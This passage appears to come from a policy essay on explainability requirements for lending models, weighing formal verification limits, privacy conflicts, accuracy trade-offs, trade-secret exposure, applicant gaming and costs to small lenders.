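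Formal checking is also limited by the size of the system. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, built a prototype that can check systems with up to several thousand states. With 200 levels of income, ten possible numbers of missed payments and a yes/no flag, our lender's formula has 4,000 possible applications, which might be manageable. A network with 300 yes/no inputs has about 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations. For now, formal checking is most practical for models simple enough for an inspector to read, though it can cover every case, while an inspector would sample only a few.

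The same language can state privacy requirements, which may conflict with the requirement to explain. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of an auction in which the price falls until someone bids. A losing bidder who sees only their own bids can't tell how early they should have bid. Seeing everyone's bids would let them work it out, but the other bidders would lose their privacy. A developer can state both requirements and have the software check whether a design meets them.

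### What the rules would cost

The satisfaction rule would cost the lender little beyond the surveys. The lender could keep its most accurate model and all its secrets, while applicants who acted on false letters would bear most of the losses.

Whether the other rules would make predictions less accurate depends on the data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that advanced models can predict better but are often harder to explain. Babic and colleagues say that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Finding one is more likely when a few summary measures capture most of the information in the data, and less likely for text and images. Most lenders have data in tables, and Rudin found that simple models often do as well on such data. A regulator could require the lender to test both kinds of model on the same past loans and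 report the difference, without settling the general question. If the network misjudged 900 of 10,000 borrowers and the formula 950, the lender would have to argue that 50 fewer mistakes justified using a model it could not explain as well.

If neither an interpretable model nor a tested explanation method is available, the accuracy and combined rules would exclude the model from decisions that require explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would still allow complex models that perform better, as long as firms adopt adequate safeguards. That is reasonable for a bank's internal forecasts, but a safeguard does not give a refused applicant a reason. The insurance supervisors suggest a useful compromise in which firms use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune simpler ones. Our lender could use a network to find applicants for whom its formula predicts badly, then correct the formula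 and keep making decisions with it.

Truthful explanations can expose trade secrets, since even short letters can reveal a simple formula. Suppose a competitor collects three letters stating the income each applicant needed. An applicant with no missed payments and no flag needed 25,000, one with a missed payment needed 40,000, and ours, with a missed payment and the flag, needed 62,500. The competitor can work out that a missed payment counts as much as 15,000 of income and the flag as much as 22,500. A regulator can inspect the formula in confidence, but the lender can't explain its refusals truthfully to many people without revealing something about the formula.

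Applicants could also use explanations to game the system, raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay. For example, an applicant might give a cousin's address outside the flagged area. Paying bills on time is not gaming, because it makes the applicant a better risk. The lender can often prevent gaming by checking addresses and incomes instead of keeping the criteria secret. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator's draft guidance lets a firm limit an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or guard against a demonstrable risk of manipulation. The firm must still explain as much as it can, say that it has limited the explanation and why, and tell the person how to complain. According to Hogan Lovells, a general concern about secrecy or gaming is not enough to justify limiting an explanation.

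Small firms would find the combined rule the hardest to afford, because a test on readers costs about the same however many customers a firm has. A €50,000 test would add €100 per applicant for a lender with 500 applicants, but only ten cents for one with 500,000. The accuracy rule is easier for a small lender with a simple formula, because the lender only has to store a few numbers for each case and can check a letter in seconds. A regulator or trade association could reduce the cost of the combined rule by testing standard letters once and letting small lenders fill in the factors. The lenders would still have to make sure the factors were the right ones.
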